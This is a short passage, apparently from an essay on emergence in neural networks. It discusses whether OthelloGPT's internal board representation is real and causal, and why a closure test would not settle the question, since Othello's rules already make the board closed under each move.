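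One of their candidates for emergence is OthelloGPT, a transformer that was trained only on sequences of legal Othello moves and formed an internal representation of the board. They caution that this representation may be a large collection of heuristics and that there was only weak evidence that it caused the model's predictions. A closure test would also face the same problem as with belief states. The rules of Othello already make the board closed given each new move, so recovering the board from the activations wouldn't show that one internal board state produces the next.
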